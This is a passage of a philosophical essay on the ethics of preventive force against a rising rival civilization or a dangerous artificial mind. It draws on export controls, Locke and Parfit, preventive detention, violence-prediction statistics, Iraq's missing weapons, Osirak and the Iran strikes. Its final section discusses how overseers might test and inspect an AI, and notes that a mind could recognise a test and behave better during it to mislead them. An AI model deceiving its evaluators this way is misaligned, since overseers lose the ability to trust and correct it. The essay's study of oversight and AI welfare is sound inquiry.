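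Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. In November 2026 the American government issued a rule to restrict this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not ban the chips.

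A country that declines to sell its own products is refusing help, even if some of its companies would like to sell them. The new rule goes further because it affects whom a Malaysian data centre may serve. The threatened penalty is fairly mild, since a foreign operator that continues without a licence risks "future export restrictions", not an attack.

Sellers often attach conditions to a sale, and buyers of new chips will know them beforehand. Imposing conditions on chips that a foreign company already owns is harder to defend. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold had 90 days to get a licence, which at least gave them some notice.

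The government's stated reason for the rule is national security, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The chairman of Congress's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also welcomed the rule, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), because it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". Unlike fear of attack, which is a reason to keep chips from a possible aggressor, a wish to stay ahead would be a reason to keep them from any competitor, however peaceful.

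Withholding chips may not slow a rival in the long run. The Trump administration defended H200 sales by arguing that they discourage Chinese companies such as Huawei from working harder to catch up. The controls also have gaps. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions claims of black-market sales and says some of Nvidia's newest processors turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

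China is not much like the young civilization, because it is a nuclear power that could already do the United States enormous harm. But the controls show how refusing help can become more coercive. A refusal has little effect if someone else supplies the same thing, so a government that wants its refusal to work has a reason to interfere with other suppliers.

Suppose a third civilization offered the young civilization reactor designs. Humanity's agent could argue against this, or refuse to trade with the third civilization if it went ahead. Threatening to bomb the third civilization would coerce a party that had done nothing wrong. Such a threat might be permissible if the third civilization knowingly supplied weapons for a planned attack on humanity, because it would then share responsibility for the attack.

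### Taking unowned resources first

Humanity's agent might leave the young civilization and its helpers alone but claim the surrounding stars before the civilization can reach them. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that people can come to own unowned land by working it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Someone who drinks from a river wrongs nobody, because plenty of water remains for others. Locke also held that nobody may take more than he can use before it spoils. An agent that claimed stars only to keep them from the young civilization would violate at least the spirit of this second condition.

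How much humanity should leave for the young civilization depends on who has a claim and what the claim is to. Suppose both civilizations could eventually settle the same 100 star systems, and humanity can reach all of them first. If civilizations have equal claims, humanity should leave 50. If individuals have equal claims, it should leave about nine, because the young civilization's billion people are one eleventh of the total population.

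The American philosopher Robert Nozick defended a weaker condition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that taking something is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off than if everyone had remained free to use it. Under this condition, humans might claim all 100 systems if they compensated the young civilization, for instance by selling it cheap energy from those systems. But a civilization that depends on its neighbour for energy may reasonably think that the energy does not make up for its lost independence.

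Nozick had a good reason for weakening Locke's condition. If supplies are finite, somebody will eventually find nothing left to take. Whoever took the last piece failed to leave enough, so she should not have taken it. But then the person before her left her nothing she was allowed to take, so he was wrong to take his piece too, and the same reasoning applies to everyone back to the first person. The part of the universe anyone could ever reach is finite, so a strict reading of Locke might forbid all settlement.

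Expansion could also determine which civilizations come into being. The economist Robin Hanson and his co-authors model this in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). In their model, "grabby" civilizations appear at different places and times, expand in every direction, visibly change the space they occupy, and stop only when they meet one another. Once they have filled the universe, no later species can arise in an empty part of it. The model uses this deadline to explain why humans have appeared so early in the universe's history.

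The model describes what expansion might do but does not address whether it is permissible. It also assumes that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests instead that machines might spread without making visible changes, in which case a star system that looks empty might already belong to someone.

Settling an empty planet takes no force, but keeping others off it might. Suppose humans claimed every system around the young civilization and turned its ships away when they arrived. This would confine the civilization just as a blockade would. To avoid this, the agent could promise to reserve some systems for the civilization, along with a route to them, and make that promise while humanity could still easily break it.

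### Preventing a rival from existing

If humanity's agent decides not to build a certain kind of artificial mind, nobody exists who can complain of being left out. The case is less simple when the agent builds a different mind instead. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such choices as the "non-identity problem" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

In one of Parfit's examples, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child now. If she waited, she could give a child a much better start, but it would be a different child. As long as the child she has now gets a life worth living, she has not made that child worse off, because the child would otherwise never have existed. Parfit nevertheless thought there was a moral objection to her choice. He held that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived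 instead.

A developer might similarly choose between creating a very capable mind with ambitions of its own and creating a limited one that is easier to control. If the limited mind has a life worth living, it can't say it would have been better off as the capable one, because it would not have existed. So creating the limited mind wrongs neither mind in the usual way, though on Parfit's view it could still be the worse choice if the capable mind would have had a better life.

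The same reasoning might seem to permit sterilizing a planet that has only microbes. Microbes are not persons, and any civilization that might descend from them does not yet exist. On Earth, humans appeared more than three billion years after the first microbes. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the microbes would give rise to a civilization, and a 5% chance that such a civilization would destroy humanity. Sterilizing the planet would remove a one-in-20,000 risk to humanity.

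If we count both possible futures and value them equally, the expected loss from sterilization is 20 times the gain. The ratio is the same for destroying the young civilization, before requiring any extra margin for killing. It would be inconsistent to deny the claims of everyone on the other side because they are merely possible people, yet count the humans who would be in danger billions of years from now. Those humans are merely possible people too, since which of them ever live will depend on what happens in the meantime.

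Refusing to build a dangerous artificial mind is much easier to defend, because the mind might threaten people who are already alive. But other people may want to build it, and an agent that stopped them would be using force against them, even though the mind itself would have no complaint.

The argument also does not allow the agent to prevent births in the young civilization. Although the children would never exist, forcibly sterilizing their would-be parents, who do exist, would be a terrible wrong. The 1948 Genocide Convention counts "measures intended to prevent births" within a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as genocide if the aim is to destroy the group.

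### Restraining artificial minds

Restraining an artificial mind that already exists may wrong it. Safety researchers might want to confine a system to a few computers, watch everything it does, deceive it in tests, change what it wants, or shut it down. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Long, Sebo and Sims point out that such measures would raise serious ethical questions if anyone used them on humans. MINT Research, in *AI Welfare*, considers their identification of this tension between safety and welfare the sharpest conceptual contribution in the recent literature.

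In *AI Welfare Risks*, Moret extends the worry to ordinary training. Restricting the behaviour of near-future AI systems might harm them, and so might reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others. Moret sees a partial conflict between preventing these harms and keeping AI safe, and proposes that AI companies adopt policies to reduce the risk to their systems.

*Understand, align, cooperate* accepts that there are real tensions between protecting humans and protecting AI systems but argues that the two aims mostly support each other. It says that many of the best ways to protect AI systems would also protect humans, and that people who think only about the trade-offs may overlook them. This seems right about some kinds of research. If developers could tell what a system wanted, they could detect a dangerous goal and also avoid frustrating harmless ones. Knowing what a system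 wants helps less with confinement, because confining a system that wants to leave its computers would still frustrate it.

Nobody knows whether any of this applies to present systems. MINT Research cites estimates of at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI existed in 2025, and a 50% chance that it will exist by 2050. Consciousness would not by itself make a system a person, since mice are probably conscious but aren't persons. But even a small chance that a system is a person can matter when it has many copies. If there were a 4.5% chance that a million copies of a system were persons, deleting them would destroy 45,000 persons in expectation. Pausing them and keeping the files would be much easier to justify, because someone could start them again.

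People already confine others who have done nothing wrong. In 1907 New York's health authorities confined Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without being ill. They released her in 1910 after she promised to stop cooking for a living. She worked in a laundry for lower pay, then went back to cooking under another name. In 1915 an outbreak at the hospital where she worked infected 25 people and killed two, and the authorities confined her again until she died in 1938.

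Mallon was not to blame for carrying typhoid, though she was partly to blame for the second outbreak. Her first confinement could be justified only by necessity, so the city owed her more than it would have owed a convict. It should have made her confinement as comfortable as possible, regularly reviewed whether she still had to stay, and compensated her for lost work. Compensation might also have made everyone safer, because she would have had less reason to return to cooking.

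Preventive detention means confining people because of what they are likely to do. In 2011 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against the country's system of detaining dangerous offenders after they had served their sentences. The court held that these detainees were no longer being punished, so their conditions had to be clearly better than those of prisoners. They were also entitled to therapy that might lead to their release, and to regular review by a court.

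Some legal philosophers would limit such detention further. Alec Walen argues that the state normally owes people who can govern themselves a presumption that they will obey the law, though they can lose it by committing serious crimes. Kimberly Ferzan argues that the state may restrain a responsible person before he commits a crime if he has culpably started towards committing it, much as one may stop an attacker in self-defence. Both views would count against confining a responsible artificial mind solely because of a forecast that it is dangerous, even an accurate one. Both would more readily permit confinement once the mind had tried to sabotage its overseers.

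A new mind has no record of behaving well, however, and a court could not easily punish one that had copied itself onto thousands of computers. It may be more like a child, whose parents limit its freedom until it shows that it can manage more. This would support temporarily restraining a mind that had done nothing wrong, as long as it had a real prospect of release. Reviewers could widen its access one step at a time. They should not work for a company that profits from keeping it confined.

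Decent conditions for such a mind are harder to specify, since nobody knows what, if anything, makes its existence go well. Its keepers could at least try to find out what it prefers and grant the requests that are easy to meet. They could also set aside money or computing time as compensation, although this would do little good if the mind could not use it.

### When the danger comes from one's own design

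Nobody designed the young civilization to be dangerous or deliberately gave Mallon typhoid. If a laboratory had infected her during an experiment, it would have owed her much more than the city did. It could not have treated her danger to the public as bad luck and left her to bear most of the burden.

Developers who build a dangerous mind are more like the laboratory. They might say that switching the mind off would only withdraw help, because they own the computers and pay for the electricity. But in 1993 McMahan said that withdrawing aid counts as letting die when the agent did not cause the need for it. He later dropped this condition, and *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* explains what replaced it. If you infect someone, keep him alive and then disconnect him, disconnecting him only lets him die, but you have still killed him by infecting him.

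Creating a mind is different from infecting a healthy patient, because the mind did not exist beforehand. But its developers made a being that cannot survive without their computers. Parents also create a being that depends on them, and owning the food doesn't entitle them to stop feeding it. If an artificial mind is a person, its developers seem to have a similar duty to keep it running, or to store it safely until someone can run it.

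They might instead appeal to the non-identity problem and argue that the mind would not have existed without its restraints, so perhaps it has no complaint as long as its life is worth living. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a couple who agree to have a child in order to sell it into slavery. The child's life would be worth living and it would not have existed otherwise, but hardly anyone thinks this makes the arrangement acceptable. Even if creating the child did not harm it, the child has a claim not to be enslaved once it exists.

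The developers also had milder options before they built the mind. They could have made it less capable, tested a smaller version, or not built it. A necessity justification requires that no milder measure would work, and they cannot easily rely on an emergency they knowingly created. This does not require them to free the mind if it would then kill people, but they owe it more for confining it and should have set money aside for this before they began.

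Most humans would have had no part in building the mind but would still need protection from it. Humanity's agent could restrain the mind on their behalf and make the developers pay for decent conditions, independent review and compensation. If the agent had itself built the mind, humans could not let the agent alone decide how long to confine it.

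## How well threats can be predicted and stopped early

Confining an artificial mind or attacking a rising civilization makes sense only if someone can tell that it would otherwise do harm, and only if acting early would prevent that harm. Every view that permits early force assumes that both are sometimes possible.

### Rare attackers and imperfect tests

Suppose humanity's agent surveys 1,000 young civilizations, 20 of which would later attack. Its test correctly identifies 90% of the attackers and 90% of the peaceful civilizations. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 attackers, along with 98 of the 980 peaceful civilizations. Only about 16% of the 116 flagged civilizations would ever attack. If the agent destroyed every flagged civilization, it would destroy 98 peaceful ones and still miss two attackers.

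A test that is right 90% of the time mostly flags peaceful civilizations, because the base rate, the share of attackers in the whole group, is only 2%. For 90% of the flagged civilizations to be real attackers, the agent could wrongly flag only two of the 980 peaceful ones, so it would have to be right about peaceful civilizations 99.8% of the time.

The same test is much better at identifying civilizations that can be left alone. Of the 884 it does not flag, only two, or about 0.2%, would attack. The agent could reasonably use the test to decide which civilizations to watch.

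If the base rate is 5%, as with the young civilization, a positive result raises the risk to about 32%. That is still too low for an impartial agent to pass the earlier weighing test, which required at least 50% even when only living people counted. A second positive result would raise the risk to 81%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent.

### Predicting violent people

Psychiatrists and courts have predicted violence for decades, and researchers have checked many of their predictions. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined 73 samples of 24,847 people in total from 13 countries. Assessors had rated each person's risk with a standard scoring system or checklist. Over about the next four years, 23.7% of these people offended.

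A median of 41% of the people whom the violence instruments rated as moderate or high risk went on to commit violence. In the middle half of the samples, the figure ranged from 27% to 60%. The instruments rated 92% of the people who became violent as moderate or high risk, but they rated only 36% of the others as low risk. As in the example of the 1,000 civilizations, low-risk ratings were more accurate, since 91% of the people who received them did not become violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support detaining or releasing people based on these instruments alone.

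In a typical sample, about a third of the people became violent. If an instrument with the same error rates assessed the 1,000 civilizations, it would flag about 646 of them, but only 18 of those, fewer than 3%, would be attackers.

Newer reviews are no more encouraging. They mostly report the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. The four tools with enough good data scored between 0.64 and 0.72 for violence. The reviewers judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias.

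*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies covering 597,665 people. In large studies by independent researchers, the tools' scores for predictive performance ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Tools tended to look better when their own developers had helped to test them, so an agent that tests its own forecasts may overrate them. Only two of the studies reported whether the predicted number of reoffenders matched the actual number. Both tested a tool for predicting sexual offences, which overestimated the number by 90% in one study and by 30% in the other, though the second result could be due to chance.

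One recent tool scored 0.71, about the same as the better tools in these reviews. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of it on 1,770 people, 43% of whom reoffended within two years.

Some predictions that these studies counted as wrong may have been right, because most researchers relied on official records and would have missed unreported violence. On the other hand, the behavior of the people studied ought to be comparatively easy to predict. They were already known to courts or psychiatric services, they belonged to a species that psychologists have studied for more than a century, and the forecasts covered years rather than centuries.

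### The weapons that Iraq did not have

Governments face a harder problem than clinicians because the people they are trying to predict hide what they are doing. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of about 1,750 people, searched for the weapons that American intelligence agencies had described. President Bush then appointed the WMD Commission to find out why the agencies had been wrong. The commission's *Case Study* compares the agencies' October 2002 estimate with what the group found.

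| Subject | American estimate, October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Iraq had restarted its programme and could build a weapon by the end of the decade | No evidence that Iraq had tried to restart it after 1991 |
| Biological weapons | Iraq had weapons and mobile plants for making more | No evidence of stockpiles or mobile plants |
| Chemical weapons | Iraq was producing them again and probably had up to 500 metric tons | No substantial stockpiles and no credible sign of new production |
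| Missiles | Some had longer ranges than the United Nations allowed | The estimate was right |

Iraq had used chemical weapons before and had lied to inspectors, so the agencies had good reason to suspect it. But they had almost no recent information, and over time they began to presume that Iraq had the weapons and, in effect, to demand proof that it did not.

For example, most US intelligence agencies thought Iraq wanted some aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Because they knew Iraq was good at hiding things, they could treat almost any evidence as support for their theory.

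The agencies also counted the same evidence more than once. Nearly everything they had on the mobile biological plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily briefings included repeated reports on the same subject, which seemed to confirm one another even when they shared a source. The WMD Commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements. If the commission was right, honest analysts with large budgets can make errors this serious without political pressure.

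Doubts also did not reach the public. The agencies had only moderate confidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Senator Carl Levin recalled at a hearing in October 2004 that Vice President Dick Cheney had claimed "absolute certainty" about the purpose of the tubes (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence*, 2005).

Defenders of the war could say the agencies were right about what Saddam Hussein wanted. According to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004), Charles Duelfer, the head of the search, concluded that Saddam wanted weapons of mass destruction and meant to acquire them. Senator John Warner told the same hearing that Iraq could have resumed making mustard gas within three to six months. This is a serious point, but Levin replied that the administration had gone to war over weapons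 it said Iraq already had. If Iraq still had to make them, inspectors had more time to work.

Warner also said that Saddam had kept others guessing about his weapons partly to deter his neighbours. A young civilization that suspected older civilizations of attacking weak ones might likewise pretend to have weapons it lacked, and humanity's agent might then attack because of the bluff.

Agencies can also underestimate threats. In November 1990, American analysts judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret programme and was much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had thought. This surprise made them more inclined to assume the worst in 2002. An agent can easily overcorrect for its mistakes in the same way.

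### Osirak

That secret programme may have resulted from preventive force. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned the raid, but many people later praised it as the model of a successful preventive strike.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the Osirak raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. The raid also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb. The new programme was badly run, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon.

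*Revisiting Osirak* also suggests that the original danger was smaller than Israel believed. According to the summary in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Iraq's programme lacked direction before the raid, political support for a weapons option was inconsistent, and the reactor was poorly suited to weapons work. Iraq would probably also have lost its supply of foreign fuel if it had misused the reactor.

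This is a single case, so it cannot show what strikes usually do. Saddam might have ordered a bomb even without the raid, because Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran. But the raid clearly did not remove the threat, and it made the threat harder to see. The analysts who underestimated Iraq in 1990 were looking for a programme that Iraq had hidden after its reactor was bombed.

### How often do strikes work?

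Two studies cover a larger set of cases. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines whether bombing nuclear facilities affects the spread of nuclear weapons. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) surveys cases in which states bombed such facilities or considered it, and finds that attacks are relatively rare. Besides Osirak, the attacks include Iraqi raids on Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor in the 1980s, American bombing of Iraq in 1991 and Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007.

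With so few cases, an apparent pattern could be due to chance. If each strike had only a 50% chance of working, at least five out of six would still succeed about 11% of the time. The cases are also hard to compare, because some attackers were already at war with the target and others struck in peacetime. When a programme ended after a war, the defeat or the inspectors who followed may have ended it, rather than the strike.

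Attackers also do not choose their targets at random. In a separate statistical study covering 1941 to 2000, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider doing so, if they had fought that country before, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. Such countries might have pursued a bomb with unusual determination even if nobody had attacked them. Comparing bombed programmes with the rest could therefore make strikes look less effective than they are. It could also make strikes look more effective than they are, if attackers prefer programmes that are small and easy to destroy.

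International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* finds no support in the record for the claim that air strikes always achieve what the attacker wants. A limited strike may halt a nuclear programme for a while, but it may also drive the work underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Targets with advanced nuclear skills may respond by trying harder.

### Buying time

Supporters say that this asks too much of strikes. A strike that only delays a bomb may still be worthwhile if it allows time for something else, such as a change of government. An article from the Washington Institute argues that sceptics focus on technical damage and neglect the dangers of the alternative, which is trying to deter a nuclear-armed Iran. According to the article, a strike would succeed if it led Iran's government to give up the parts of its nuclear programme that could produce a weapon.

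Syria is the best example in the case for stopping threats early. Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. In 2014 the Islamic State captured the surrounding region. Nobody planned for that when Israel bombed the reactor, but the strike may have kept a working reactor out of the Islamic State's hands.

Whether delay helps depends on how the target responds. Suppose a country that is left alone has a 20% chance of building a bomb ten years from now. Over the next 20 years, it would be armed for an expected 0.2 × 10, or two years. A strike that delayed any bomb by three years and changed nothing else would reduce this to 1.4 years. But if the strike also made the country more determined and raised the chance of a bomb to 50%, the expected time would increase to 0.5 × 7, or 3.5 years. With that higher chance, the strike would reduce the expected time below two years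 only if it delayed the bomb by more than six years.

An essay in The American Interest, written two years after the invasion of Iraq, drew a more moderate lesson from that failure. It argued against further wars of regime change fought almost alone, but in favor of keeping preventive force for narrower uses, because governments can often deal with new dangers most effectively before they become imminent. That may be true of terrorists who have nearly finished training. It is much less persuasive when the danger is 200 years away, since setting the young civilization back by 20 years would only delay the same 5% risk, unless humanity used those years to reduce it.

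### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders in June 2025, saying that Iran was close to being able to build a bomb. On 22 June the United States also bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex near Isfahan. Three months earlier, the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that US intelligence agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. But Iran had been enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and much higher than power stations need.

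President Trump announced that the strikes had completely obliterated the enrichment sites. In a leaked preliminary assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated a delay of a few months. The director of the CIA said rebuilding would take years, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had been monitoring the sites, agreed that the damage was severe but thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

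The Institute for Science and International Security, an independent research group in Washington, judged that the attacks had effectively destroyed Iran's enrichment programme, but warned that Iran might still have enriched uranium and centrifuges it had not yet installed. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because rebuilding a large industry takes years, while building a small hidden plant might take months if the uranium survived.

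Before the attacks, inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The strikes wrecked machines that inspectors could see, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was. This made it harder to detect a secret weapons programme like the one Iraq had started, though it does not prove that Iran started one.

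By March 2026 the United States was at war with Iran again, and President Trump again justified the war as a way to stop a future threat. The first round of bombing had not convinced the attackers that they were safe.

In *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence*, a podcast interview with the philosopher Gildea, Rodin said the new war with Iran could be justified only by evidence that Iran had nuclear weapons or was very close to having them, and was very likely to use them. He thought there was no such evidence. He accepted that attacks sponsored by Iran could justify proportionate force to stop them, but he thought this war was very different because its aims shifted between changing the regime and ending the nuclear programme.

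He also thought the war was unnecessary. In a 2015 deal with the Obama administration and other governments, Iran had accepted inspections and limits on enrichment. Rodin considered the deal imperfect but said it had provided much of what Trump wanted. The deal was no longer available in 2026, but the United States had abandoned it in 2018. A government cannot easily claim that war is necessary after it has given up the milder option itself.

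Rodin's deeper objection would apply even if the forecast were excellent. He imagines that he is having an affair with the wife of a violently jealous man, who is looking through some papers and is about to find a letter that reveals it. Rodin is almost certain that the man will then try to kill him. He thinks it would still be wrong to kill the man first, because the man has so far done nothing but look through papers. Rodin does allow defense against some dangers that are not imminent. If someone has already started a machine that will kill you in a year, and this is your only chance to stop him, you may act now.

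A supporter of the war might say that Iran had already begun an attack by calling for America's destruction while enriching uranium. Rodin answers with what he calls the conspiracy paradox. If declaring hostile intentions and preparing to carry them out justifies an attack, then a government that announces a policy of preventive war and prepares for it gives its enemies the same justification.

Rodin thinks it is very hard to establish that one side's preparations are defensive and the other's are not when old enemies are each arming out of fear of the other. He may be too pessimistic, since inspectors and historians can sometimes tell who began an escalation. But a government that relies on this distinction has to be right about its enemy's motives as well as its weapons, and in 2002 American intelligence agencies were wrong even about Iraq's weapons.

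Rodin thinks a lack of intelligence is dangerous because a government that knows nothing feels vulnerable, and he favours agreements that require both sides to disclose what they are doing and admit inspectors. Opponents of early force also make forecasts, such as that a general permission for preventive war would make the world less stable. Rodin finds this plausible but is unconvinced, because he sees little good evidence for it.

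### What carries over to other civilizations

The numbers from prisons and nuclear programmes do not apply to other civilizations. Nobody has observed a civilization develop beside a stronger one on another planet, so there is no base rate. A real agent would have to make up a figure or derive it from a theory of how civilizations behave. To be 95% confident that fewer than one civilization in 20 attacks its older neighbour, the agent would need to watch 59 of them reach parity without any attacking.

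Human history is a poor guide to how an alien rival would behave. States that overtook their rivals have sometimes attacked them and sometimes not, but those states shared one small planet and were run by members of one species. An alien civilization might have no states, or might think about revenge, territory and death in ways that humans would not recognize. Signs that would make human analysts suspicious might not indicate a threat. A ring of missiles around a planet could be for deflecting asteroids, just as the aluminum tubes that some American analysts thought Iraq wanted for enriching uranium were for rockets.

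Distance would make these mistakes harder to correct. An inspector who doubts a report about a factory in Iran can visit if Iran agrees, but a distant observer might wait centuries for an answer. Humanity's agent can visit the young civilization, so it could make small predictions, such as how the civilization will settle its next internal dispute, and trust its larger predictions less if the small ones turned out wrong.

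The reasons errors were so common in Iraq do apply here, because they have little to do with Iraq in particular. An agent that starts out suspicious, has little information and expects to be deceived can interpret almost anything as a threat. The lesson of Osirak probably applies too, at least to any civilization that can hide things and wants to survive. If humanity's agent bombed a reactor on the young civilization's planet, it would give peaceful people a reason to build the next one underground.

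### What carries over to artificial minds

Overseers could inspect an artificial mind far more closely than anyone can inspect a government. They could record everything it did, examine its internal workings, and pause it while they considered what they had found. They could also put identical copies of it in the same situation thousands of times. If a mind would do something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, then 3,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of revealing this at least once. A government that wants to know how Iran would behave in a crisis can't run repeated tests like these.

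This would give overseers something like a base rate, but only for that mind in those situations. Running 3,000 copies of one mind shows very little about a different mind, or about the same mind after further training. A clever enough mind might also mislead overseers by recognizing the test and behaving better during it, just as Saddam's government showed inspectors what it wanted them to see.

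Looking inside the mind could help, but overseers might misread what they found. Suppose a pattern of activity appeared whenever the mind was planning to deceive someone, but also whenever it read a detective story. Overseers who saw the pattern could wrongly conclude that the mind was planning a deception, just as the agencies mistook a possible use of the tubes for the real one. The overseers could at least test for this error by giving the mind more detective stories and checking whether the pattern appeared.

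Early action would also be easier to reverse, since overseers can restart a paused mind. But pausing one mind does not remove the knowledge of how to build it. If a government destroyed every promising system it found, some developers would probably move their work to secret laboratories, where outsiders could not inspect the minds they built. Iraq moved its nuclear weapons work into secret facilities after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981.
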